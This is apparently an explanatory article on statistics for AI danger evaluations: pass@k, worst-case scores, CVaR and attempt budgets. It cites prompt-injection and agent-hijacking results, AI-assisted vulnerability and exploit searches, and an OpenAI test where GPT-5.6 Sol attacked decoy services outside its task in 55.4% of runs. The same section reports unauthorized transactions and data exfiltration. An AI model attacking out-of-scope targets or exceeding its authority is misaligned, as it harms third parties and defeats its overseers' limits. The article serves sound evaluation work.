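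The exponent follows from a rough argument. After k attempts, the system has probably solved a task if its p is well above 1/k and probably hasn't if its p is well below. The unsolved share is therefore close to the share of tasks with p below 1/k, which under the beta distribution is proportional to (1/k)ᵃ. Halving the unsolved share takes twice as many attempts if a is 1 and four times as many if a is 0.5. Late successes come mainly from tasks with p around 1/k, which can look impossible in a few runs.

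Schaeffer and colleagues prove that a power law appears whenever the density of tasks behaves like this near zero and, under mild conditions, only then. They also checked the explanation against real results on 128 maths problems and 159 harmful requests that safeguards should block. The chance of failure fell exponentially on each problem and request, including for models whose average followed a power law. The average for one model, Llama 3 8B, didn't follow a power law. Repeated attacks on it succeeded on every request within the budget, so there was no group of extremely resistant requests to slow the average's fall.

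A real test set has a limited number of tasks, so its curve can't follow a power law indefinitely. Once k is far above 1/p for the smallest nonzero p, the curve becomes exponential again. If some tasks are impossible, it levels off at their share of the test set instead.

Results at small k can't show which of these will happen. GPT-5.6 Sol's results of 55.8% and 68.7% fit a beta distribution with a ≈ 0.23, which implies a pass@100 of about 85%. They also fit a test set where 31% of the programs are impossible and Sol succeeds 81% of the time on the rest, which would keep pass@100 at 69%. Many evaluators face the same uncertainty because they stop at a small k, such as the five attempts in results from the UK AI Security Institute.

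### When attempts aren't independent repeats

The formula requires every attempt to be a fresh draw with the same p. Kazdan and colleagues note that this rules out systems that reflect on their failures, repair code after seeing it run, or adapt their requests to get past a safeguard. More generally, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ),

where p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds if the first has failed, and so on. Suppose an agent starts at 0.02 on a severe task and learns enough from each failure to add another 0.02 to its chance. Its probability of success within ten attempts is about 69%. With p fixed at 0.02 it would be 18%.

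Some of OpenAI's tests allow this kind of learning. In its revised version of MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, an agent may submit up to three solutions and see the score of each before improving it. OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra against attackers that adjust their strategy to its answers, and counts the defence as successful only if it holds in all n attacks. This is pass-all-n for the defender, or 1 minus the attacker's chance of at least one success. A p measured on first attempts would not be accurate for later attempts in either test.

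Attempts can also fail for the same reason. Suppose a severe task has a p of 0.04 on half of real targets and is impossible on the other half, perhaps because their owners have installed a software update. The average p is 0.02, as for System B, but 200 attempts against a single target produce at least one success only about 50% of the time, not 98%, because retrying can't succeed against an updated target. An actor who can switch targets avoids this limit. Failures that alert a defender also make later attempts less likely to succeed, which is one reason a realistic k may be small.

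Extra tokens can also go toward more reasoning within a single attempt. On SRE-Bench, four attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol at high reasoning effort used about 284,000 output tokens per program and solved 23.3% of the programs. One attempt at maximum effort used about 242,000 tokens and solved 55.8%. The set-up can matter as much. In the benchmark's public-facing test, Sol had its safeguards on, used a standard agent program, and had at most 500 steps and six hours per attempt. It fully solved 31.5% of the programs that produced a gradable result. That is 24 points below the 55.8% result, a larger difference than the 13 points Sol gained from three extra attempts. An evaluator who measures p in a restricted set-up and then raises k will miss the improvement that a less restricted set-up would bring.

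Pass@k also assumes that someone can recognise a success. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle with access to the tests chooses the best of k samples. They measured how much the oracle helps, using a version of Codex further trained on standalone functions. With 100 samples per problem, choosing one that passed the tests solved 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the sample with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5%, not far above the 37.7% solved with a single sample.

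Whether an actor has such an oracle depends on the task. Someone trying to get into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt worked, while someone following instructions for a long laboratory procedure may not know for weeks. SRE-Bench gives agents no scoring feedback during a run. GPT-6 Astra solved 191 programs in all four attempts, 69 in some but not all, and two in none. Its pass@4 of 99.2% applies to someone who can test each answer, while someone who picks one of the four at random will be right 88.0% of the time, which is the mean success rate.

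Grading errors also accumulate with k. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one failed attempt in 200. That hardly affects the mean success rate. But over 200 attempts at a severe task, System A, which can't do the task at all, would have a 63% chance of at least one apparent success.

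## Worst-case scores and conditional value at risk

A worst-case score is the most dangerous result over a stated set of tasks, set-ups, attackers or attempts. In the ten-task example, System A scores 0.9 and System B scores 2.0 on their worst tasks, measured by expected harm per attempt. Using the worst single outcome instead gives 1 for A and 100 for B, because B can succeed at a severe task and A can't. Both methods produce worst-case scores, so a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states what is in the set and what "worst" refers to.

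### When one success is enough

Some decisions depend on whether a system can do something at all. If a developer has promised extra security for any model that can complete a certain attack unaided, one confirmed success is enough to require that security. Averaging that success with failures from weaker set-ups would only hide the capability.

Failing to observe a dangerous behavior proves much less than observing it. In one of OpenAI's tests, evaluators planted decoy targets around very hard hacking problems to see whether a model would attack something outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI warns that this result doesn't show Astra would respect every limit in real settings, since the test covered only two decoy services in one unusual kind of task.

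The worst-case score over categories of harm can be much higher than the average. OpenAI also tested its models in realistic workplace applications with many opportunities for mistakes. Sol's overall rate of misaligned outcomes was 18.8%, but its rate for unauthorized transactions was 38.0%. A policy on when to ask for approval cut the overall rate to 8.0% and the worst-case score to 8.8%, which was now for data exfiltration. For Astra, the same policy lowered the worst-case score from 6.8%, for unauthorized transactions, to 4.5%, for data exfiltration, even though its rate of data exfiltration rose slightly from 4.3%.

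### Maxima from unequal searches

A maximum can only stay the same or rise as the set grows, and part of the rise is noise. If ten set-ups all have a true p of 0.1 and each is run ten times, the best-looking one will show a success rate of about 26% on average. With a hundred such set-ups, the best will show about 39%, although none is more dangerous than the others. Fresh runs of the winning set-up would bring the estimate back to around 10%.

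The rest of the rise can be real, because a longer search finds attacks or set-ups that work better. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports an example from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or website that an AI agent will read. The US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published the tests in January 2025. Against an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, while the strongest new attack, which testers had developed for that model, succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed their attacks on one random part of the tasks and measured them on the rest, so luck on the development tasks can't explain the increase.

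An evaluator who ran only the existing attacks would therefore have reported a worst case of 11% for the same agent. Limits on computing have a similar effect. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that raising the cap on an agent's computing changes both its measured capability and how fast the best models appear to improve. Comparing two maxima is fair only if the searches were about equally thorough. Otherwise the evaluator can plot the maximum against the size of the search, or rerun whatever produced each maximum and compare the new scores.

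A very large search can also give every model the same worst-case score. NIST describes a public competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Attackers succeeded at least once against all 13, so a worst-case score over all attempts would not distinguish them, even though the success rate was 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the attempts were spread evenly, each model faced almost 20,000, enough to produce about a hundred successes even at the lower rate.

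### Safeguards that must hold in every attack

When OpenAI tests a safeguard against adaptive attackers, it uses the worst-case score over n attacks, so the safeguard passes only if it holds in all of them.

The GPT-6 Astra system card reports a test of this type by Gray Swan, a company that develops tools for testing AI systems by attacking them. The test used 1,810 curated prompt injections from competitions held in early 2026, covering coding, tool use and computer use. The estimated chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested, was 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

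These figures are consistent with very different levels of risk from a single attempt. If all the behaviours were equally easy to elicit, Astra's 8.5% would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt. If attacks always elicited a few behaviours and never elicited the rest, the single-attempt rate would also be 8.5%. The forecast for 100 attempts would be about 45% in the first case and 8.5% in the second. The attacks also come from competitions held before Astra's release, and CAISI's results show how much attacks developed for a particular model can raise the success rate.

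CAISI found that the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% when testers tried each attack 25 times. Differences between cases limit the gain, since the remaining 20% must come from cases where nearly every attempt fails.

Both averages give equal weight to tasks with very different consequences. One of the five tasks was sending a harmless email to a stranger, and another was emailing out the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. CAISI notes that stealing data had a low success rate but would do much more damage, while running a malicious program was likely to succeed and highly consequential.

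The set-up can matter more than the number of attempts. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking and no safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. An average over the two environments would not describe either one. A company that uses only the coding environment should use the result for that environment, while a worst-case score over both is right for someone who doesn't know where the model will run.

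### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The worst-case score depends on a single extreme result. Finance has two less extreme measures of the tail, which use a chosen level β, such as 0.95. Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest amount such that the loss, which here is harm, is at or below it with probability at least β. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 1 − β fraction of cases, so it is never smaller than VaR at the same level.

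Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate both at once:

CVaR = min over α of {α + E[max(L − α, 0)]/(1 − β)}.

Here α is a trial cut-off, and max(L − α, 0) is the amount by which the loss exceeds it. A small increase in α raises the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by that amount times P(L > α)/(1 − β). The two effects balance when the chance of exceeding the cut-off is 1 − β, and that cut-off is the VaR. The expression then equals the VaR plus the average excess over it in the tail, which is the CVaR. With a sample of losses, the evaluator replaces the expectation with an average over the sample, without assuming a shape for the distribution.

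In the ten-task example, the loss is a task's expected harm per attempt, and β is 0.8, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fifth of tasks. System A has eight tasks at 0.9 and two at zero, while System B has eight at 0.6 and two at 2.0. The CVaR is therefore 0.9 for A and 2.0 for B. The formula gives the same result for B with a cut-off of, for example, 1. The two severe tasks each exceed that cut-off by 1, so the CVaR is 1 + (1 + 1)/(10 × 0.2) = 2.0.

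VaR reverses the ranking. It is 0.9 for A but 0.6 for B, because 80% of B's tasks have an expected harm of no more than 0.6. VaR shows where the worst fifth of tasks begins, but not how severe the harm gets within that fifth. Raising the harm of B's severe tasks a thousandfold would leave B's VaR at 0.6.

Test sets contain many ties, which can make a simple tail average wrong. An evaluator who averaged every task at or above B's VaR of 0.6 would include all ten tasks and get 0.88, the harm-weighted mean, instead of the correct 2.0, which the minimisation formula gives without adjustment. Rockafellar and Uryasev's original paper avoided this problem by assuming that losses vary continuously. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to losses that come in jumps, as they do in any finite sample.

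### How VaR can penalise diversification

Suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100 and otherwise lose nothing. An investor who puts everything into one loan has a 95% VaR of zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. An investor who splits the money equally has a 7.8% chance of losing at least 50, so the VaR is 50. The split portfolio therefore looks riskier by VaR, although splitting reduces the chance of losing everything from 4% to 0.16%. CVaR ranks the two correctly, at 80 for the single loan and about 52 for the split portfolio.

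Artzner and colleagues used such examples in the 1990s to argue for what they called coherent risk measures. A coherent measure never falls when losses get worse in every case. It rises by a fixed amount when that amount is added to every loss, and it doubles when every loss doubles. It is also subadditive, meaning the risk of a combination is never more than the sum of the separate risks. CVaR meets all four conditions, but VaR is not subadditive.

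Subadditivity matters when an evaluator checks dangers one at a time. One attempt by System B at a severe task has a 95% VaR of zero, because 98% of attempts do no harm. A developer who reported the VaR of three attempts separately would report three zeros, but the three together have a 5.9% chance of at least one success, so their combined VaR is 100. The CVaR is 40 for one attempt and about 102 for three, which is within the subadditivity limit of 120 (3 × 40).

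Daníelsson reports that banks and their regulators have clearly preferred VaR, mainly because it needs less data and is easier to check against later losses. *Subadditivity re–examined*, an earlier version of the same work, finds in theory and simulations that VaR is subadditive in most practical applications, but those applications are financial. VaR fails when a large loss has a probability just below the cut-off, and rare success at a severe task fits that description.

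### Why CVaR needs a harm scale

The severe tasks enter the tail only when each success probability p is multiplied by harm. For a dangerous capability, the CVaR of the success probabilities alone selects the easiest tasks. System B's highest fifth by p contains two ordinary tasks with a p of 0.6, while its severe tasks, at 0.02, fall at the other end. The result would be 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, the same order as the mean success rate, and the severe tasks would have no influence on it.

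The conclusion then depends on the accuracy of the harm figures. B's CVaR over the worst fifth is higher than A's if a success at a severe task does more than 45 units of harm, but B's harm-weighted mean is higher only above 60. Between 45 and 60, B is therefore more dangerous by CVaR and A is more dangerous by the mean. Where two capabilities together allow more harm than both would separately, the harm scale also needs an entry for the combination.

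The evaluator must also say what counts as a case. The 2.0 for B is an average over tasks, using each task's expected harm. The cases could instead be individual attempts at randomly chosen tasks. An attempt by B does 100 units of harm with probability 0.004, 1 unit with probability 0.48, and none otherwise, so the worst fifth of attempts averages 2.98 units. Expected harm averages a rare disaster with the many failures at the same task, while using attempts as the cases keeps them separate.

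### One formula for all the summaries

All of these summaries are weighted averages of the same ordered list. Arrange the outcomes from mildest to worst and let q(u) be the outcome at position u, where u runs from 0 to 1. A summary is then

∫₀¹ w(u) q(u) du,

where the weights w(u) are never negative and add up to 1 over the whole range.

| Summary | Weight at position u |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1 everywhere |
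| CVaR | 1/(1 − β) above β, zero below it |
| Expected worst of k draws | k·uᵏ⁻¹ |
| VaR | all of it at β |
| Worst-case score | all of it at 1 |

The chance that k independent draws all fall at or below position u is uᵏ, and its derivative, k·uᵏ⁻¹, is the weight for the worst of k draws. If the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the integral with this weight equals pass@k. Using the weight k(1 − u)ᵏ⁻¹ instead gives the expected mildest of k draws, which for the same binary outcome is pass-all-k.

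Acerbi proved that a weighting of this kind is coherent when the weight never falls as outcomes get worse. CVaR and the expected worst of k draws satisfy this condition. VaR does not, because it puts all its weight on one quantile and none on worse outcomes. Cherny and Madan used the worst of several draws to judge the performance of trading strategies.

Choosing k is much like choosing the level of a CVaR. The average position under the weighting k·uᵏ⁻¹ is k/(k + 1), and the average position within the worst fraction f is 1 − f/2. These are equal when f = 2/(k + 1), so the expected worst of nine draws emphasizes the tail about as much as the average of the worst fifth does, and 39 draws correspond to the worst 5%. For System B's ten expected harms, the expected worst of nine draws is 1.81, close to the average of 2.0 for the worst fifth.

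An evaluator who has measured n outcomes can estimate the expected worst outcome among k attempts without collecting more samples. The estimate is a weighted sum of the measured outcomes. When they are sorted from mildest to worst, the i-th outcome gets the weight C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), which is the share of all groups of k in which it is the worst. With four outcomes and k = 2, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. If each outcome is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the sum is the unbiased estimator of pass@k.

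### Tail scores for language models

OpenAI has used both kinds of weighting. Its goodness@0.1 metric measures how safely a model responds to the 10% of jailbreak techniques (ways of getting around its refusals) that work best on each request. This is a CVaR over techniques at level 0.9. OpenAI also introduced worst-at-k for HealthBench, its test of answers in health conversations. Worst-at-k is the expected lowest score among k answers to the same conversation.

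A minimum is also affected by grading errors. OpenAI now believes that HealthBench is close to its noise ceiling, where better models can no longer score noticeably higher. Astra scored 58.3 on it and Sol 57.0. If grading adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of 16 equally good answers will score about 9 points below their true quality, so a drop of that size in worst-at-16 could come entirely from grading error.

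*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) uses CVaR as its main measure of social harm. It tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, and three language-model judges scored each answer from 0 to 1 for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. The paper combines the four scores into H = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)(1 − h₃)(1 − h₄), then converts H to the log-risk −ln(1 − H). The table gives the mean log-risk and its average over the worst 5% of prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

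| Model | Mean | CVaR, worst 5% | Share of total log-risk in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 35% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 33% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 | 22% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 22% |
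| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 23% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Abhishek and colleagues' main results give little support to their conclusion that averages largely hide the worst-case harm. The rankings by mean and by CVaR are identical except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap places, and the researchers warn that some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable. Models whose means are within 10% of each other differ by at most 14% in CVaR. The researchers recommend using CVaR to exclude models above a set risk limit, but a limit of 4 on the CVaR would admit the same five models as a limit of 0.6 on the mean.

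The harm scale also affects the scores. Without the logarithm, the CVaR for 10 of the 11 models lies between 0.96 and 1, so they are hard to tell apart. With the logarithm, an H of 0.999 counts as 1.5 times as bad as an H of 0.99, and nothing in the data shows that this ratio is right. The authors say the scores are useful for comparisons but are not real-world harm rates, and that a low score may mean only that a model refused to answer.

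Individual judges affect the tail of the score distribution more than the middle. SHARP combines the three judges' scores with a formula that favours the highest. If two judges give 0 and one gives 1, the combined score is 0.78, compared with a plain average of 0.33. A single harsh judge can therefore push a prompt into the worst 5%. The judges didn't know which model had written an answer, but two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models tested.

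A method called RareTrap estimates the probability of reaching a fixed severity, the reverse of VaR, which gives the severity at a fixed probability. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested ten open-weight models for extremely long answers and endless repetition, and tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long answers. Both behaviours waste computing power and are rare with ordinary prompts, and their severity is easy to measure, for example by counting tokens.

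RareTrap estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. It draws prompts from a stated distribution, keeps those that produced the most severe responses, and samples new prompts whose responses are at least as severe. If each of three stages keeps the worst tenth and 30% of the final sample exceeds the severity limit, the estimated probability is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003. Ordinary sampling would need about 3,300 prompts on average to find one such case. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations.

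The probability holds only for the chosen prompt distribution. Eshra and colleagues build this distribution from the vocabulary of a separate language model, and their estimates changed substantially when they used a different one. They therefore present the results as controlled comparisons between models, not as estimates of how often these behaviours occur in real use. Forecasting that frequency, as Jones and colleagues try to do, requires prompts that resemble real ones.

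### The choice of tail level

CVaR depends on a level that someone has to choose. Banks commonly use 90%, 95% or 99%, but there is no particular reason to use those levels for dangerous tasks. The table shows how much the choice affects CVaR for individual attempts at randomly chosen tasks in the ten-task example.

| Worst fraction of attempts | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.72 | 0.88 |
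| 20% | 1 | 2.98 |
| 5% | 1 | 8.92 |
| 1% | 1 | 40.6 |
| 0.4% | 1 | 100 |

System B is more dangerous at every level, but it could be 1.2 times or 100 times as dangerous depending on the level. An evaluator could therefore choose the level after seeing the results to make B look alarming or harmless. Fixing the level beforehand or reporting the whole curve prevents this.

In *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) compare models at every level instead of choosing one. They use scores where higher is better, so the dangerous tail is at the bottom. If one model's average over its lowest-scoring fraction is at least as high as another's for every fraction, anyone who dislikes risk should prefer it. Its mean must also be at least as high, because the fractions include 100%. When each model is ahead at some fractions, Nitsure and colleagues measure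 how far each is from meeting this condition and rank the models accordingly. In their main example, Google's Flan-T5 came close to last in these rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common measure of how often a model beats the others.

Given the stated harms, System B is more dangerous than System A by this test at every level. If a severe success did 50 units of harm instead of 100, the curves would cross and the ranking would depend on the level chosen. The level would then have to come from outside the data. It could be based on the number of attempts an actor could make, which sets k in the expected worst of k draws.

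### Few results in the tail

A tail average uses only a small part of the data. SHARP's worst 5% contains about 45 of its 901 prompts, and at a level of 99% the tail would contain only nine. In the ten-task example, the worst fifth is two tasks. Averaging the highest estimates also produces an upward bias, as taking the maximum does. If ten tasks are equally harmful, all have a true p of 0.1 and get ten runs each, the two highest success rates will average about 0.23, while the true CVaR is 0.1. This bias is a little smaller than for the single highest rate, and it shrinks with more runs per task.

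Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the shape of the tail, meaning how quickly extreme results become rarer, adds anything to the mean and the CVaR. Statisticians describe this shape with a number, ξ. Zero means the tail falls off exponentially, a positive value means a heavier tail, and a negative value means severity has an upper limit. Zhou decided before the main runs that a clear difference in ξ between two models would count only if they had practically equal means and CVaRs, enough extreme results and a good statistical fit, and if ξ stayed stable when the threshold for "extreme" moved.

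A pilot with 2,000 prompts was too small to measure reliably how adding noise to one model's inputs affects ξ. The estimate rose from 0.69 to 0.97 with noise, and the fit passed a standard test, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. The pilot had only 100 results beyond the threshold for each condition. The standard error of the difference, by the formula Zhou uses, is (1 + ξ)√(2/100), or about 0.26, so the pilot's difference of 0.28 was roughly one standard error. Detecting a difference of 0.1 would take at least 1,570 extreme results per condition, even for a tail with ξ near zero.

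The scoring program also made tails look heavier than they were. It rates toxicity between 0 and 1, and the highest scores were clustered near 1, which distorted the estimates of ξ. For the four models in the main test, these estimates were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate very heavy tails. After Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0. The claim that models with equal means and CVaRs differ in tail shape failed under both this scoring program and a second one.

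CVaR can still be useful despite these results, because they concern the shape of the tail and CVaR measures its size. But they suggest why CVaR may add little information beyond the mean on some tests. In all four conditions of the pilot, the average over the worst tenth was between seven and eight times the mean, so that tenth accounted for at least 70% of the total toxicity. When the tail contributes that much, the mean and the CVaR tend to rise and fall together.

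## How many attempts an actor could make

An attempt budget is the number of attempts that an actor could plausibly make at a task, given money, time, the risk of detection and any physical work. This number is the k to use in pass@k. In the ten-task example, System B has a p of 0.02 on a severe task, so an actor with one attempt has a 2% chance of success and an actor with 200 attempts has a 98% chance. Reporting the 98% would be alarmist if the actor could realistically try only five times.

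The number of possible attempts depends on the actor as well as the task, and developers often decide who the actor is before they choose tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among large AI developers, describes how these developers work with domain experts on threat scenarios, which set out how a danger could lead to severe harm, and then design evaluations around them. A scenario about a lone novice or a criminal group could also state how many times that actor can try.

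### Expected cost per success

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and an actor keeps trying until one does. Let E be the expected number of attempts. The actor always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the actor then needs another E attempts on average. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p. If p is 0.02, a success takes 50 attempts on average.

If an attempt costs c on average and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Irregular calls this the expected cost per success and estimates it by dividing the total cost of all runs by the number of successful runs. The table shows its results for one model on two challenges. The last column is calculated.

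| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success | Budget for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 | about $670 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 | about $2,850 |

An actor whose budget equals the expected cost of one success can make about 1/p attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. When p is small, there is about a 37% chance that all of those attempts fail. A 95% chance of at least one success takes about 3/p attempts, or 175 runs of the cryptography challenge. An actor who set aside $670 for those runs would spend about $213 on average, because they could stop at the first success.

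With a fixed budget, an actor can be less likely to solve the challenge with the higher success rate per run. The network challenge has the higher rate, but $1,000 buys only 24 runs of it, for a 64% chance of success, compared with 262 runs of the cryptography challenge, for a 99% chance. The expected number of successes per dollar is p, the success rate per run, divided by c, the cost per run. A model with half the p at a tenth of the cost therefore gives an actor five times as many expected successes for the same money. For this reason, Irregular recommends also checking whether smaller or older models offer better value. It adds that if a model became 100 times cheaper with no other improvement, the cost of a $100,000 attack would fall to $1,000.

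The cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops a failing run. In the network challenge, successful runs cost $7.15 on average and failed runs about $41.60, because a failed run can continue to the 1,000-iteration limit. If every success cost at most $10, an actor who stopped each run at $10 would pay about $240 per success instead of $965. A few successes may have cost much more than the average, so the real saving could be smaller.

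*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) plots success against a spending limit. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, a challenge counts as solved at a given budget only if the model spent no more than that on tokens, and success rises steadily with spending. On a set of defensive tasks, in which models investigate records of past intrusions, the strongest models come close to their best results within about 20 tool calls. A low limit would therefore understate these models' ability to attack more than their ability to defend.

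When a system never succeeds, the expected cost per success is undefined. Irregular asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since failing after $10,000 of tokens is much stronger evidence that the system can't do the task than failing after $2. It also recommends reporting token counts, because a task that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Even at today's prices, a skilled group with its own tools may pay less than the evaluator did, and a novice who can't reproduce the evaluator's set-up may pay more.

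### Searches that relied on rare successes

Security researchers' first-hand accounts show that people do make hundreds of attempts when a single success is valuable enough. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), Sean Heelan described testing OpenAI's o3 on a vulnerability he had already found by hand in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. He gave the model the same 3,300 lines of code 100 times. It reported the vulnerability in 8 runs, made a false report in 28, and concluded that there was no bug in 66. (These counts add up to 102, so at least one must be slightly off.) Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the vulnerability in 3 runs out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 found it in none.

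Heelan then gave o3 about 12,000 lines of code, again 100 times, and it found the known vulnerability only once. But in another run, o3 reported a similar vulnerability that he hadn't known about, which turned out to be real. A grader looking only for the known vulnerability would have marked that run as a failure.

In 2026, Anthropic ran larger searches with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered strikingly good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities.

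The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The whole search cost up to $20,000, which is the cost per success if only the most serious flaw counts. The same runs produced several dozen other findings, and if there were 40 of them and they all count, the cost was at most about $500 each.

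Each agent in these searches also concentrated on a different file, so the runs weren't repeated attempts at one task, and one serious flaw in a thousand runs isn't an estimate of p for any particular file. The researchers started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain interesting bugs, so another thousand runs on less promising files might find less.

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* gives another example of how the cost of a successful run differs from the cost of a search. He asked agents to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability) for a previously unknown flaw in a small JavaScript interpreter. He made ten runs per agent, with a limit that came to about $30 a run for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. The run that solved the hardest task cost about $50, but four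 agents worked in parallel, so Heelan puts the true cost closer to $150.

The number of attempts needed can fall quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to have Claude Opus 4.6 write exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. Two attempts succeeded, or about $2,000 per success. Anthropic later repeated the test with Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, each model had 250 attempts, five per vulnerability, and Mythos succeeded in 181. The average number of attempts per success fell from 125 to about 1.4.

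With ten attempts per vulnerability, an actor could have expected to solve at most 8% of these tasks using Opus 4.6, but would probably have solved most of them using Mythos. A low limit on attempts is therefore not a lasting protection. But the test was easier than a real attack, because every attempt started from a known crash and Anthropic had removed some of Firefox's defences, including the sandbox that limits the damage such flaws can do. According to Help Net Security, nobody has independently replicated the results.

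### Telling real successes from false ones

Irregular argues that a challenge with a 1.7% success rate should count as "practically solved" when the cost is manageable. This works for an actor who can recognise a success, as pass@k assumes. Otherwise the actor also has to pay for checking. If an attempt costs c, a share r of attempts claim success, and checking a claim costs v, the expected cost of a confirmed success is

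(c + r·v)/p.

In Heelan's first experiment, o3 reported a vulnerability in 36 of 100 runs, and 8 of the reports were right. Suppose a run costs $1 and an expert charges $100 to check a report. Each confirmed success then costs about $460, including $450 for checking. With the longer input, Heelan puts the ratio of signal to noise at about 1 to 50, which would raise the cost of checking to about $5,100 per success. At these prices, halving the number of false reports would save far more than making o3 ten times cheaper.

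Checking whether an attempt worked takes almost no effort when a program can do it. Anthropic uses the term "task verifier" for a trusted tool that confirms whether an agent's output achieves its goal, and says such a tool also lets the agent correct itself as it works. In the FFmpeg search, a tool that detects memory errors confirmed the bugs automatically, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen a false positive. But the tool confirms only that a memory error is real. The researchers think the FFmpeg flaw they describe in most detail would be hard to turn into a working exploit, so an actor who needs an exploit would still have to test for one.

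Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report on its work with about 50 partners to secure important software, describes a case where finding vulnerabilities has become easier than checking them. Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 vulnerabilities in open-source projects that it rated high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully assessed 1,752 of these. They found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, and they confirmed 1,094 as high or critical. Checking, disclosing and fixing vulnerabilities now limits progress, and some volunteer maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down.

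An attacker needs fewer checks than a defender, who has to deal with every real flaw. The attacker can test the most promising reports and stop once one works. At a true-positive rate of 90.6%, the first report will usually be real. With about 50 false reports for each real one, an attacker would have to check around 25 on average before reaching a real one. An attacker could also try the attack on the target without having an expert check the report, but that may give the attacker away.

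### When a failure can end the campaign

Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the campaign, because the target notices and shuts the attacker out. Let S be the chance of eventual success. The attacker succeeds at once with probability p. Otherwise the attempt fails without ending the campaign, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker's chance is S again. So S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S, which gives

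S = p/(p + d(1 − p)).

If p is 0.02 and d is 0.1, an attacker with unlimited money has only a 17% chance of eventually succeeding, about the same as an attacker who makes nine attempts with no risk of detection. The table shows S for other values.

| | d = 0.01 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.02 | 67% | 17% | 4% |
| p = 0.1 | 92% | 53% | 18% |
| p = 0.5 | 99% | 91% | 67% |

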